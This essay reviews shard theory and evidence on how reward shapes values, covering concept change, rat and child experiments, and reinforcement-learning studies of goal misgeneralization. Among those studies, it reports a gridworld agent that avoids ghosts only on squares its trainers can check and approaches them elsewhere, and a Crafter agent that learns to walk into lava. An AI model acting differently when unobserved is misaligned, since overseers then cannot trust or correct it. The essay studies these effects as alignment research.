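
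In his reply to Soares on *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner wrote that he expects the robot to settle on making lots of diamonds if it has a strong diamond-shard when its shards agree on a common set of goals. Such a robot would reject a plan to adopt goals that don't involve diamonds, because the plan would lead to fewer diamonds. This reasoning is sound, but it applies only to a robot whose diamond-shard is already intact and in control.

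The robot probably changes its concepts fastest when it is young and knows least about itself, and this mechanism doesn't protect it then. Turner's plan relies on reward during that period, so the robot has to become reflective before the rewards stop or become inaccurate. One critic, who considers shard theory an improvement on earlier models, complains that it skips the steps between simple reflexes and shards that behave like rational agents. The two mechanisms would have to overlap during those steps.

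It is also unclear what a reflective robot would choose to protect. It could freeze its old representation, but it wants to get smarter, and an obsolete concept would make it worse at finding diamonds. Turner's wording allows for this, since he has the robot preserve the concept insofar as it needs the concept to reach its goals. The robot could instead translate the old concept into the new one, but then it faces de Blanc's problem. It may well see the correspondence more easily than its designers could, particularly when the new concept refines the old one. But if "diamond" splits into two concepts, the robot's present values don't settle which one to keep, so checking a proposed update against them won't give a definite answer.

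Sometimes an agent decides that its old concept was defective. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, mixed with beliefs about a creator. Biologists who adopted the new concept of fitness thought the old one had never been fully specified, so they didn't see the change as drift. A robot that thought the same about its old concept of "diamond" would see no value drift to guard against.

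### Prototypes instead of definitions

The AIXI variant fails because it looks for one exact pattern, whereas Turner's robot relies on a graded concept. If the robot learns that atoms are excitations of quantum fields, an ordinary diamond still looks the same, scratches glass and is used in engagement rings, so the concept stays active and so does the shard. This seems to explain why refining a concept is usually harmless, as long as the network keeps the old features when it learns the new physics.

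A related proposal makes the method explicit. The agent uses its new ontology to describe how it used to recognise a thing, then counts anything that procedure would have accepted as that thing. This would translate almost any concept into the new ontology, along with all its mistakes. If the robot used to mistake good fakes for diamonds, its translated goal would include good fakes. The agent keeps its old representation faithfully, but whether it keeps the value depends on whether it had wanted diamonds or things it would have called diamonds.

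Prototypes are less help with the other kinds of change. When jade splits into nephrite and jadeite, the collector has typical pieces of each, and both still attract her. She can carry on collecting as before, and that may be enough. A concept that is eliminated never had any real examples to return to. Ngo's remark about scale also applies here. A robot that stocks one warehouse can stay with ordinary stones, but if it sets out to fill a galaxy, it will have to consider materials and methods unlike any of its prototypes.

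Turner also notes that people seem to keep their values when their concepts change. Physicists still care about their friends after learning quantum mechanics, and children still love animals after learning about cells. He takes this as evidence that some process within a human lifetime keeps values attached to changing concepts, and he wants researchers to find out what it is.

Armstrong agreed with Turner that people handle such changes fairly well, but objected that they also decide afterwards which of their values were the true ones. For example, having children and enjoying sex went together until effective contraception separated them, and many people kept the enjoyment. Their ancestors, if asked in advance, would have given different answers about whether this would preserve what they valued. Turner replied that the two desires probably grew from different reinforcement, so there was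 no single value to preserve. His reply fits shard theory well, but it makes the stability of human values harder to count as evidence, since we need to know what a value was before we can tell whether it survived.

### "Near" a diamond, for an agent on a server farm

Turner lists one change of ontology as an open problem for his plan. The AI at first thinks of itself as a robot with a body, then learns that it is a program running on many machines in a server farm. Turner asks whether its values about being "near" diamonds will still activate properly. Learning this is part of becoming reflective, so the AI can't rely on already being reflective to get through the change safely.

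Here the robot's concept of itself splits, while its concept of a diamond doesn't change. Before the discovery, "near me" meant near the camera, the wheels and whatever was doing the thinking, all at once. Now the camera may be beside a diamond in Antwerp while the program runs on machines in several buildings elsewhere. The AI could drive the body to the stone or have the stone shipped to the servers. If it can operate 1,000 robots, it might want one or all of them to be near a diamond.

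De Blanc's method gives a definite answer as long as the AI has a single body. The same motor commands still bring the same diamond into view, so φ matches the old state of being near a diamond with the new state in which the body is near one. Continued reward supports the same answer if the trainer keeps rewarding the body's approach. The prototypes also support it, since they all involve a camera close to a stone. But once the AI acquires more bodies, its sensors and motors have changed, which is one of the cases de Blanc left unsolved, and the trainer has probably stopped giving rewards by then.

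Turner expects that more thought will resolve the question. A value about how many diamonds exist would avoid it, since that value doesn't involve the agent. But his plan rewards the robot for approaching diamonds, so it most directly reinforces a value that does involve the agent.

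## Evidence from people and animals

People are the main evidence for shard theory, including Turner's argument that a value can survive a change in its concept. He gives the example of physicists who still care about their friends. In 2022 Turner recommended asking how people deal with a problem before speculating about how an AI might, a habit he had picked up from Pope. Someone who wants to build a mind that cares about diamonds can start from the fact that some people already do. Something in their lives must have caused this, so an explanation exists even if nobody knows it yet. There may be no such explanation to find for a version of AIXI that cares about diamonds, because no such agent exists.

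Turner thinks alignment researchers should study how people come to value things. He imagines aliens who say they solved alignment long ago by training computers made of protein. They have forgotten how they did it, but they leave a few billion of the computers behind. Studying these computers ought to be alignment researchers' top priority, and in Turner's view people are those computers. He isn't predicting that AI will turn out well because people did. One supporter compared this with flight, since no bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft that can.

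One reader objected that people solve such problems with the crudest method that works often enough, while alignment needs an airtight one. On this view, people keep their values when their understanding of physics changes because ordinary life is an easy case, and an AI might handle an equally easy case by searching its world model for diamonds. Turner reasonably asked how the reader knew that the human method was crude, but if nobody knows what the method is, its robustness is also unknown.

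Another reader pointed out that people mostly live among others of similar power and treat much weaker creatures, such as animals, much worse. Turner's supporters replied that parents love their children and that some people become vegans for the sake of animals. One of them added that choosing the most caring of 1,000 people takes only about 10 bits of selection (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so a designer who understood what causes caring could probably go further. But that choice would be based on how people behave in ordinary life, and a defender of Turner's argument accepted that someone who had held all the power in the world since birth would probably not care much about others.

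The diamond example also leaves open which concept people value. A sceptic knew nobody who values diamonds for their chemistry, and thought marketing had turned them into symbols of wealth. Turner replied that he felt weakly attracted to owning some. Both may be right, since a person can want diamonds for what they symbolise.

According to Turner, a full explanation would include which reward circuits fired, which childhood experiences set them off and which concepts the child had already learned. He could fill in only parts of it. Experiments on animals and children can test some of the missing parts.

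### Rats that infer food

In the juice story, the baby comes to act on juice that she can't see but infers is there. Psychologists have two standard methods for testing whether an animal acts on inference or on a stored reaction.

Outcome devaluation experiments test how an animal responds to a signal after the reward it predicts has been spoiled. A rat first learns that a signal predicts food. Later, with no signal present, the experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats that food. If the rat then ignores the signal, its earlier response must have depended on what it expected to get. If it still runs to the food cup, the response was a habit that past reward had attached to the signal itself.

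Sensory preconditioning tests how a rat responds to signals that were never paired with food. The experimenter first presents signal A followed by signal B, and signal C followed by signal D, all without food. Next, food follows B but not D. Finally, the experimenter presents A and C on their own. If the rat goes to the food cup more during A than during C, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that A leads to B and that B leads to food.

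In *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012) shut down the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes, in rats. The rats stopped responding to cue A but still responded to cue B. The region therefore seems necessary for inferring a value from a model of the world, but not for using a value stored ("cached") from earlier experience.

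The rats appear to build this model before any signal predicts food. Sadacca, Wied and colleagues (2018), in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, recorded from neurons in the same region and found that their activity began to reflect the pairing of A with B during the first stage. A recording can't show whether the rats need this activity to learn the pairing. To test this, Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, gave 21 rats a light-sensitive protein that let them silence the region with a laser. They silenced it only while presenting the pairs of signals in the first stage. A control group of 22 rats got the laser without the protein.

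Each rat met each pair 12 times. In the final test, the 22 control rats responded more to A than to C, but the silenced rats didn't. Both groups had learned equally well that B meant food. The evidence is modest, since chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the controls' nearly 5 per cent of the time (p = 0.046). But *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) found the same pattern in a smaller group of rats.

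Hart and colleagues then combined the two methods. They let 13 of the control rats eat sucrose pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Some got the injection right after eating and the others a day later, so only the first group learned to dislike the pellets. When A came on again, the first group went to the food cup less than the second during the first two trials. Both groups soon stopped going because no food arrived.

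This result is some evidence against another explanation of A's influence. During the food stage, B might have reminded the rat of A, and the reward could then have given A a value of its own. Such a value should persist after the pellets are spoiled, but Hart and colleagues saw no sign of one. With 13 rats and two informative trials, they could easily have missed a small one.

Lever pressing gives a more direct test, because a rat will work to turn on a signal that it has come to value in its own right. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, rats pressed more for B than for D but no more for A than for C. *Preconditioned cues have no value*, another paper from this line of research, distinguishes value stored in a signal from value inferred from a later outcome.

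These experiments support Pope and Turner's claim that reward-trained animals can act on things they have only inferred. They also show that "values attach to concepts" needs careful reading, because the rat knows enough about A to predict B, and A changes its behaviour, but the value seems to stay with the food. This is consistent with Pope and Turner's view that a shard favours whatever plans the world model predicts will lead to its object.

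The experiments can't show whether the rat is after food. A rat that wanted only reward, and used its model to predict it, would also go to the cup when it heard A and lose interest once the pellets made it ill, as would a rat that wanted a sweet taste. AIXI would pass both tests too. The results show that behaviour depends on a world model, but an experiment would have to offer food without the reward, or reward without the food, to show which the rat is after.

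People make the same kind of inference. In *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference*, participants predicted rewards from signals that had never accompanied a reward. While they looked at such a signal, brain scans detected activity patterns for both the signal that had followed it and the reward. This is good evidence that people represent the whole chain from first signal to reward, though a scan alone can't show that the representation causes the prediction.

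### Reward without the food

In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner rewarded rats with electrical stimulation of the brain instead of food. They implanted electrodes and found places in the brain where the rats would press a lever to switch on the current. Some rats pressed until they were exhausted and ignored food and water even when they were starving.

Shard theory predicts that a rat will keep pressing a lever that stimulates its brain through an electrode, although this behavior looks like strong evidence against the theory. Each press brings reward, which strengthens whatever led to the press. Turner claims that an agent has no reason to seek out a source of reward it has never tried, and may refuse one if it foresees the effects. A rat can't foresee what the electrode will do, so it has no basis for a choice until it has pressed the lever, perhaps by accident, and by then its values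 have already changed.

Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give someone any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. He expected people to refuse to plug in, even though they could foresee the experiences it would give them. Refusing seems to show that a person cares about really having friends and not only about feeling as if she did.

But she may also refuse because she is attached to the life she has, whatever it is like. We could test for this status quo bias by asking her to imagine that she has been in the machine all along and may now leave for a life she doesn't know. If she would rather stay, her first answer is weak evidence about whether she values reality. She may also doubt that the machine would work. For the same reasons, when the adult in Pope and Turner's story declines a wire in her brain, we can't tell from her refusal alone that a juice-shard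 caused it.

### Children and perfect copies

A perfect copy of a loved object makes a cleaner test because it should look and feel exactly like the original. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) showed children a machine that seemed to copy any object. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen put the replicas inside.

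According to Significant Objects (2010), a blog that retells the experiment, 43 children aged three to six took part, and they chose the copy of an ordinary toy, a "stretchy man", 62 per cent of the time. Even if all 43 were given this choice, children choosing at random would produce a split that uneven about one time in eight, so it is safest to say they had no clear preference. But in the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, Hood said that when the object was one they took to bed every night, a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy it. Most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

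Hood and Bloom conclude that young children become attached to individual things, whatever those things look or feel like. A child who valued a blanket only for the sensations it gave would be indifferent between two that felt the same. Children were also more willing to accept a replacement for a favourite toy than for an attachment object, so ownership alone doesn't explain their preference for the original.

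A child's attachment to a particular blanket fits shard theory, but it goes beyond Turner's account of diamonds. The robot in that account approaches whatever strongly activates its concept of a diamond, so it would value a perfect copy just as much. The child wants the original blanket, which differs from a perfect copy only in its history. About two-thirds of children aged four or five say they have had their special object since infancy. If reward produced the attachment, it must have done so through a concept that includes the blanket's history.

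A simpler explanation is that the children didn't trust the machine. A child who suspects that the copy will smell wrong has good reason to keep the original, even if all she wants is the smell. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), a machine seemed to duplicate a hamster, and the results suggest that young children regard some mental properties as separate from physical ones. They might similarly believe that a copied teddy bear lacks something that theirs has. If so, they still care about something they can't see, but they want the better bear rather than this particular one.

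Hood and Bloom ran a second study with somewhat older children, whose average age was between six and seven. These children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but showed no such preference for another kind of valuable object. The Queen's belongings had probably never brought them any reward. They must have learned from other people that such things are special, or worked it out from what they knew about queens.

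### When a world view changes

None of these experiments tested what people still value after their understanding of the world changes. Armstrong suspects that human values look stable mainly because people are limited. If people could alter their own minds and become much more intelligent, he expects that different parts of them would prove stable and that much of what they now value would disappear. Turner asked whether Armstrong thought that someone who understood the consequences would take a pill that gave him values opposed to his own. Armstrong conceded that he had put the point badly and turned to contraception instead. Turner's question covers changes a person can foresee, but people seldom foresee how a new belief will affect what they care about.

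Suppose a religious woman gives to charity for years, then stops believing in God but keeps giving. She may have re-expressed the old value in her new terms, as shard theorists would hope. But she may also give out of habit, like a rat that still runs to the food cup after the food has gone bad, or because her friends still belong to the church and would notice if she stopped. Or she may only ever have cared about the poor, in which case the concept behind her giving never changed.

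Devaluation suggests a way to separate some of these explanations. If she gave in order to please God, losing her belief removes the outcome she wanted, much as the lithium chloride spoiled the pellets. If she then stops giving, the value depended on the old concept. If she continues, researchers still have to rule out habit and social pressure, for instance by checking whether she gives after moving to a town where nobody knows her and her old routines are gone. A questionnaire that finds former believers resembling believers can't separate these explanations. Researchers would also have to question the same people before they left their religion, because those who leave may have differed from the start.

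If an experiment weakens a belief for half an hour and the participants' behaviour doesn't change, their values may have survived, or the belief may not have weakened enough to affect those values.

### Values that come from other people

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, agrees with shard theorists that reward gives people a collection of learned behaviours with no single goal behind them. But he thinks that what people usually mean by human values comes mostly from language. Children hear adults talk about fairness and loyalty, and their brains learn these concepts by prediction, much as a language model does. The concepts are linked to one another by association, and some, such as "good" and "right", already have strong positive associations.

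Millidge thinks this web matters most when people are comfortable. Hunger and thirst supply strong rewards, but someone with enough to eat gets few of them and has to decide how to act by asking what they should do. The answer depends largely on what their culture has taught them. The cortex can also send signals to the reward circuits, for example that a snake is only a photograph. Millidge suggests that such signals can make it rewarding for people to live up to a concept they first learned through language.

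On his account, a concept can also gain value from other concepts linked to it. If a person likes one policy and keeps hearing it mentioned together with another, the two become more closely linked in her mind, and she starts to like the second. He uses this to explain why people's views on logically unrelated political questions so often go together. This departs further from the juice story, where a concept gains influence by being active when reward arrives.

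The rats are a small reason for caution about Millidge's account. They heard A together with B, and B became valuable, but they would not work to hear A. Association alone therefore doesn't always transfer value. This doesn't refute Millidge, because a dozen pairings of simple signals are very different from years of political talk. He describes his account as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details, but it explains the Queen's belongings more easily than a history of rewards does.

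Millidge's account also predicts that habits of thought can outlast the values and concepts that produced them, because the brain learns the habits separately. If so, the charitable woman may have a habit of thought as well as a habit of giving, which would make it even harder to tell her habits from a value.

Another critic compared shard theory with textbook neuroscience and found that it describes conditioning well but neglects what psychologists call top-down influences, such as conscious plans. For example, a person may automatically reach for a carton of juice, then stop because it belongs to a colleague. A sufficiently detailed shard theory could describe this as one shard outweighing another. The critic replies that people learn most of the concepts in their long-term plans from what others say or do, rather than from their own rewards. Pope and Turner accept that imitation plays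 a part, so the disagreement is over how much of human value their account of reward explains.

The critic also denies that conditioning needs a concept. In one experiment, participants searched for coloured circles and earned money for finding certain colours. Those colours later caught their attention immediately, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine. The reward seems to have become attached to a colour, a sensory feature like a diamond's sparkle. Pope and Turner allow for such reflexes, and catching someone's attention is a much weaker influence than guiding her plans. Still, the experiment shows that the early, sensory stage of the juice story persists into adulthood.

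The critic also points out that a dog raised with the same experiences as a child would end up with quite different values, although its brain has most of the same parts. This counts against the idea, which shard theory is sometimes taken to imply, that experience shapes values far more than brain structure does. Pope could reply that dogs have different reward circuits, so the same events reward them differently. This would be consistent with what he says about heritability, but it means that we can't predict what an animal will value from its experiences alone.

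## Experiments on small game-playing agents

Researchers who train an artificial agent on a video game choose all of its rewards, whereas nobody can list every reward that a dog or a child has received. The researchers can also repeat the training a hundred times, and can read and change the activity inside the agent's network. However, the games are very simple.

### The coin and the end of the level

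In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

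They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what the reward was for. To distinguish it from incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function R, which gives the path the probability

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R),

where the sum is over possible reward functions and η(R) is the prior probability of each. The other is that the agent follows some fixed rule without a goal, and its probability is a similar average over rules. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the first explanation makes the path more probable. In a small grid of squares, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had a goal when it walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 when it got stuck. The calculation is too large for CoinRun,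 so there the researchers had to judge from the agent's behaviour.

The coin, the wall and the direction "right" had all accompanied every reward. To find out which of them mattered, Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's actor and critic separately. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was in view. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right through it all 114 times it got there. So the actor's behaviour depended on the direction and the critic's prediction on the wall, and neither depended much on the coin.

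This result shows that reward can strengthen a very crude feature. That is unsurprising on Pope and Turner's account because, unlike Turner's diamond robot, these agents started with random weights and had no concepts when the rewards began. The result doesn't show whether the agent wants reward, because it had only ever received reward at the right-hand end, and an agent that wanted reward might also expect to find it there.

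Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent go for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent seek coins anywhere. These levels serve the same purpose as the contrast cases in the toy gradient example.

The agent's reliance on location was harder to remove in a maze game, where the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues then trained with the cheese spread over larger and larger regions around the corner. The agent improved, but location still influenced it until the region was quite large, even though the cheese had long since stopped being reliably in the exact corner.

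*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this maze in which the cheese goes to a random square with probability α and to one corner otherwise. Regret is the difference between the most reward an agent could have got and the reward it gets, and minimax regret training aims to make the largest regret in any maze as small as possible. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret in any maze with the cheese elsewhere, so this training should give weight to those mazes even if a low α makes them rare.

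In another of the 2021 experiments, the agent came to pursue a means to the reward. It received reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was usually short of keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying.

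### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained a maze agent to find a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 tests, which suggests it had learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each picture before the agent sees it, which makes lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained more than 1,000 agents in it, enough to measure how much the result varies between training runs.

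The experiment began with 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many preferred the line.

The explanation appears to lie in how a computer stores colour. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent trained to find a yellow line can do it with either channel alone. Suppose the background is black, so that an object with a value of zero in a channel is invisible there:

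| Channel the agent relies on | Red line against yellow gem | Green line against yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible | Only the gem visible |
| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel will go to the gem when the line is red, because it can't see the line. When the line is green, it sees both objects equally brightly and may then choose by shape. For an agent that relies on the red channel, the green line is the invisible one, and the red line looks as bright as the gem. The original backgrounds weren't equally bright in all three channels, which may be why so few agents chose the red line.

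On black backgrounds, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, though many had no strong preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents' choices between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

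Many of these agents had learned to look for brightness in one color channel, and which channel depended partly on the random seed. The agents hadn't learned "yellow" as people see it. Among another 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still very good at mazes. A researcher who trained ten agents would probably not have seen one like it.

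Turner hopes to predict an agent's values from its history of reinforcement. Here every agent had the same kind of history, but their preferences differed, so at best one could predict a range of possible preferences. The seed had this much influence because training never separated the channels. Including red and green lines as contrast cases would make the seed matter much less.

### Inside the maze network

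None of these experiments examined how the actor represents its target. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), from Turner's group, did so in one of the cheese-maze networks, which has 3.5 million weights. In that network's training mazes, the cheese was always within five squares of the top right corner in each direction.

Turner had predicted, roughly, that the network would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes the corner, and that it would tend to go to the corner and look for cheese once there. To test such ideas, the group collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a square they call the decision square.

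The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so the cheese had more influence than the second half of the prediction implies. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for guessing "cheese" every time. One of these distances, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, improved the predictions even after the group allowed for the number of steps the mouse would have to walk. A piece of cheese just behind a wall therefore attracted the mouse more than its walking distance would suggest. The pattern was mostly the same in more than a dozen other networks with different training regions.

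The same network follows different targets in different mazes, and the maze partly predicts which one. This fits the idea of shards that are active in some contexts. It may also reflect the network's design. A convolutional network first combines pixels that are close together, so cheese near the mouse in the picture could easily have more effect on the mouse's next step.

Next the group looked at the network's activity about halfway through its layers, where it has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at pictures of these grids, the group found 11 channels whose positive values appear where the cheese is.

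To test whether these 11 channels affect what the mouse does, Mini and colleagues replaced their activity with activity recorded in another maze. If the channels matter because they carry the cheese's location, the replacement should change the route when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, but have little effect when it was in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed 40 per cent of the time when the cheese locations differed and 11 per cent of the time when they matched. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's location, along with something else that has a weaker effect.

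The researchers also edited the network's activations by hand. In channel 55, they set one activation to +5.5 at a location they chose and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is close to the two-box test from the first section.

The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. The group measured this by taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to each target square, which makes long and short paths comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average over all targets was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with an edit to all 11 channels. For a path of ten moves, these scores mean a 1.3 per cent and a 2.6 per cent chance, respectively, of walking it without a wrong step. Putting real cheese on the target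 square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the group didn't find.

The group also recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the network's activity as the mouse moved made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, often as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector had no effect. The group built a similar vector for the top right corner by comparing a maze with a version whose top right reachable point was higher. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. When the group combined the two successful edits, each still had its effect.

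This is good evidence that a representation of the cheese's location helps drive the mouse's choices. The group tuned the value of +5.5 by hand on one maze, so it might push the network into a state that never occurs naturally. But the swapped recordings came from ordinary mazes, and they also changed the route.

It is weaker evidence that the mouse's choices depend on a concept of cheese. The cheese always looks the same and is always in view, so the channels may track a patch of a certain colour, as the agents in the line-and-gem mazes apparently did. There is also no sign that the network compares plans, which mature shards do in Pope and Turner's account. When a reader asked whether a larger network of this type might learn proper search, Turner thought this was basically ruled out without a considerable design change, because such networks can't easily represent search.

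In October 2024, Turner wrote that shard theory was broadly correct but that he should have called it a "frame". He also wished he had set out its claims as separate propositions, which would have been easier to criticise. He said that he and Pope had never got far into its more interesting parts. He regards his group's later experiments as strong evidence that trained networks learn a blend of goals that different situations activate. The maze network supports this, although its trainers had made sure that two features went with every reward. Turner finds it harder to say what the shards of a chatbot would be than those of a maze-solver.

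### What a critic learns about diamonds

In the game Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, an agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, and it has to make the pickaxe from materials it has gathered with cruder tools. The game has 22 such achievements and gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes each one in an episode. It also adds 0.1 when the agent's health rises and subtracts 0.1 when it falls.

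In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent on this game with PPO, a policy gradient method that uses an actor and a critic. To test whether the critic had learned the rules of the game, they froze the agent after 10 billion steps, edited its observations and compared the critic's forecasts.

The diamond test used 3,483 moments at which the agent was facing a diamond, with an iron pickaxe, just before collecting it. Each moment had four versions, with and without the pickaxe and with either the diamond or ordinary stone in its place. The critic gave its highest forecast to the version with both pickaxe and diamond in 95.61 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for random forecasts. In a similar test with iron ore and the stone pickaxe needed to mine it, the figure was 87.67 per cent. The agent can eat plants only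 when they are ripe. The plant test compared just two versions, ripe and unripe, and the critic gave the ripe plant the higher forecast in 99.31 per cent of cases.

The researchers take the diamond result as strong evidence that the critic has learned when a diamond is collectable, but the ranking alone doesn't establish this. A critic that added 0.5 to its forecast for any diamond and 0.2 for any iron pickaxe, without connecting the two, would give the four versions 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and would pass every time. A better test would be whether the pickaxe raises the forecast more when a diamond is in view than when one isn't.

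Another experiment makes the simple critic less plausible. The researchers swapped the agent's possessions between an early and a late moment of the same episode. In 89 per cent of 10,000 episodes, the later possessions lowered the forecast at both moments, presumably because an agent that owns a lot has already collected most of the rewards. If a pickaxe usually lowers the forecast too, a critic that ranks "diamond with pickaxe" highest must be treating the combination differently.

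Even so, the critic only forecasts reward, and a diamond raises its forecast because the game gives reward for the first one. The study didn't test whether the same edits change what the actor does. They may not, since in CoinRun the critic's forecast peaked at a wall that the actor walked through.

The diamond is also much easier to recognise than a real one, because the agent receives a list of symbols, one of which stands for a diamond, and doesn't have to learn what diamonds look like. The agent has no memory, so it can't take into account a diamond that has gone out of view. All the diamond tests come from moments when the agent was one move from success. The agent also comes from a single training seed, which is a reason for caution given the maze experiments.

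The agent ended 69 per cent of its episodes by walking into lava, which its designers hadn't intended. Dying in lava carried no penalty, while hunger and thirst would have reduced its reward as its health fell. Regaining the health wouldn't have fully made up for this, because later rewards count for less. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, losing a point of health now and regaining it ten steps later has a net value of −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01.

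The learning rule explains this apparent pursuit of reward without assuming that the agent has any such goal. Suppose the critic forecasts −0.2 and the agent steps into lava. The reward is 0 and the episode ends, so the error r + γV(s′) − V(s) is 0 + 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2. Because the error is positive, the update makes the agent more likely to step into lava next time. The critic's forecast was negative just before 72 per cent of these deaths. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it did not behave this way, and it collected diamonds more often.

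### Choosing where a disposition forms

In all of these studies, researchers trained a network and then investigated what it had learned. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that lets a trainer choose beforehand which parts of a network learn from which data. This is the method that led Turner to revise his probability about the genome.

A network learns by passing an error signal backwards from its output, so that each unit receives a share in proportion to its influence on the units it feeds. Gradient routing multiplies each share by a number α that the trainer chooses:

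G(v) = Σ α(v, u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v.

Here G(v) is the signal that reaches unit v, the sum is over the units u that v feeds, and ∂u/∂v is the effect of v on u. If α is 1 everywhere, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 on some connection, no signal passes back along it, so that connection contributes nothing to updating the weights behind it. The trainer can choose different values of α for different examples. These choices don't change how the network computes its output.

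Cloud and colleagues tried the method on an agent in a 5-by-5 grid that contains a diamond and a ghost. The designers want the agent to go to the diamond and avoid the ghost, but they can only sometimes check which one it reached. The agent can see in advance which squares they will be able to check.

The researchers first tried ordinary training, penalising the agent for reaching a ghost when they could check and rewarding it in every other case. The agent learned to avoid ghosts on squares they could check and to go to nearby ghosts on the others. This is a small, real case of Wentworth's worry about Turner's diamond plan. The rewards depended on what the trainer could see, the agent had that information from the start, and its behaviour came to depend on it. Turner replied to Wentworth that his robot wouldn't yet represent the trainer's judgement when the rewards began, so the experiment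 doesn't contradict him, but it shows how much his plan depends on that condition.

For gradient routing, the researchers gave the network a diamond module and a ghost module and trained it to reach both kinds of square. When they could check which kind the agent had reached, they let only the matching module learn from that episode. They also trained a gate, which sets how much each module contributes, to switch on the module that was learning. When they couldn't check, the whole network learned as usual. After training, they switched off the ghost module.

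The agent then headed for diamonds, including on squares that nobody could check. With checks on 5 per cent of squares, it did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as many checks. It had some success even with checks on 1 per cent.

Most episodes trained the whole network without any routing, and Cloud and colleagues suggest the method still works because of a process they call absorption. In their explanation, the few checked episodes create the beginnings of a diamond-seeking circuit in the diamond module. That circuit is also active in unchecked episodes, so they strengthen it, and another is less likely to form elsewhere. This resembles Turner's claim that learning builds on what is already there. Cloud and colleagues saw a similar effect in a language model when they confined learning about the word "California" to one position in its internal activity.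 Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became closely associated with the same position, although the researchers had routed only "California".

The method partly solves the problem of information inaccessibility, because the trainer doesn't have to search for the diamond-seeking circuit afterwards. But it doesn't determine what the circuit responds to. If every checked diamond also sparkled, the diamond module could just as well learn to seek sparkle. The researchers add that their gridworld is very simple, that results depend on choosing the routes well, and that an agent may not behave sensibly after losing a module.

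### Represented, driving choice, lasting

The table sorts the experiments under the three claims from the first section.

| Experiment | Does the network represent the target? | Does that drive its choices? | Does the influence last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, and lines against gems | Nobody examined the actor's internal activity | Behaviour follows a direction or a colour channel | Not tested |
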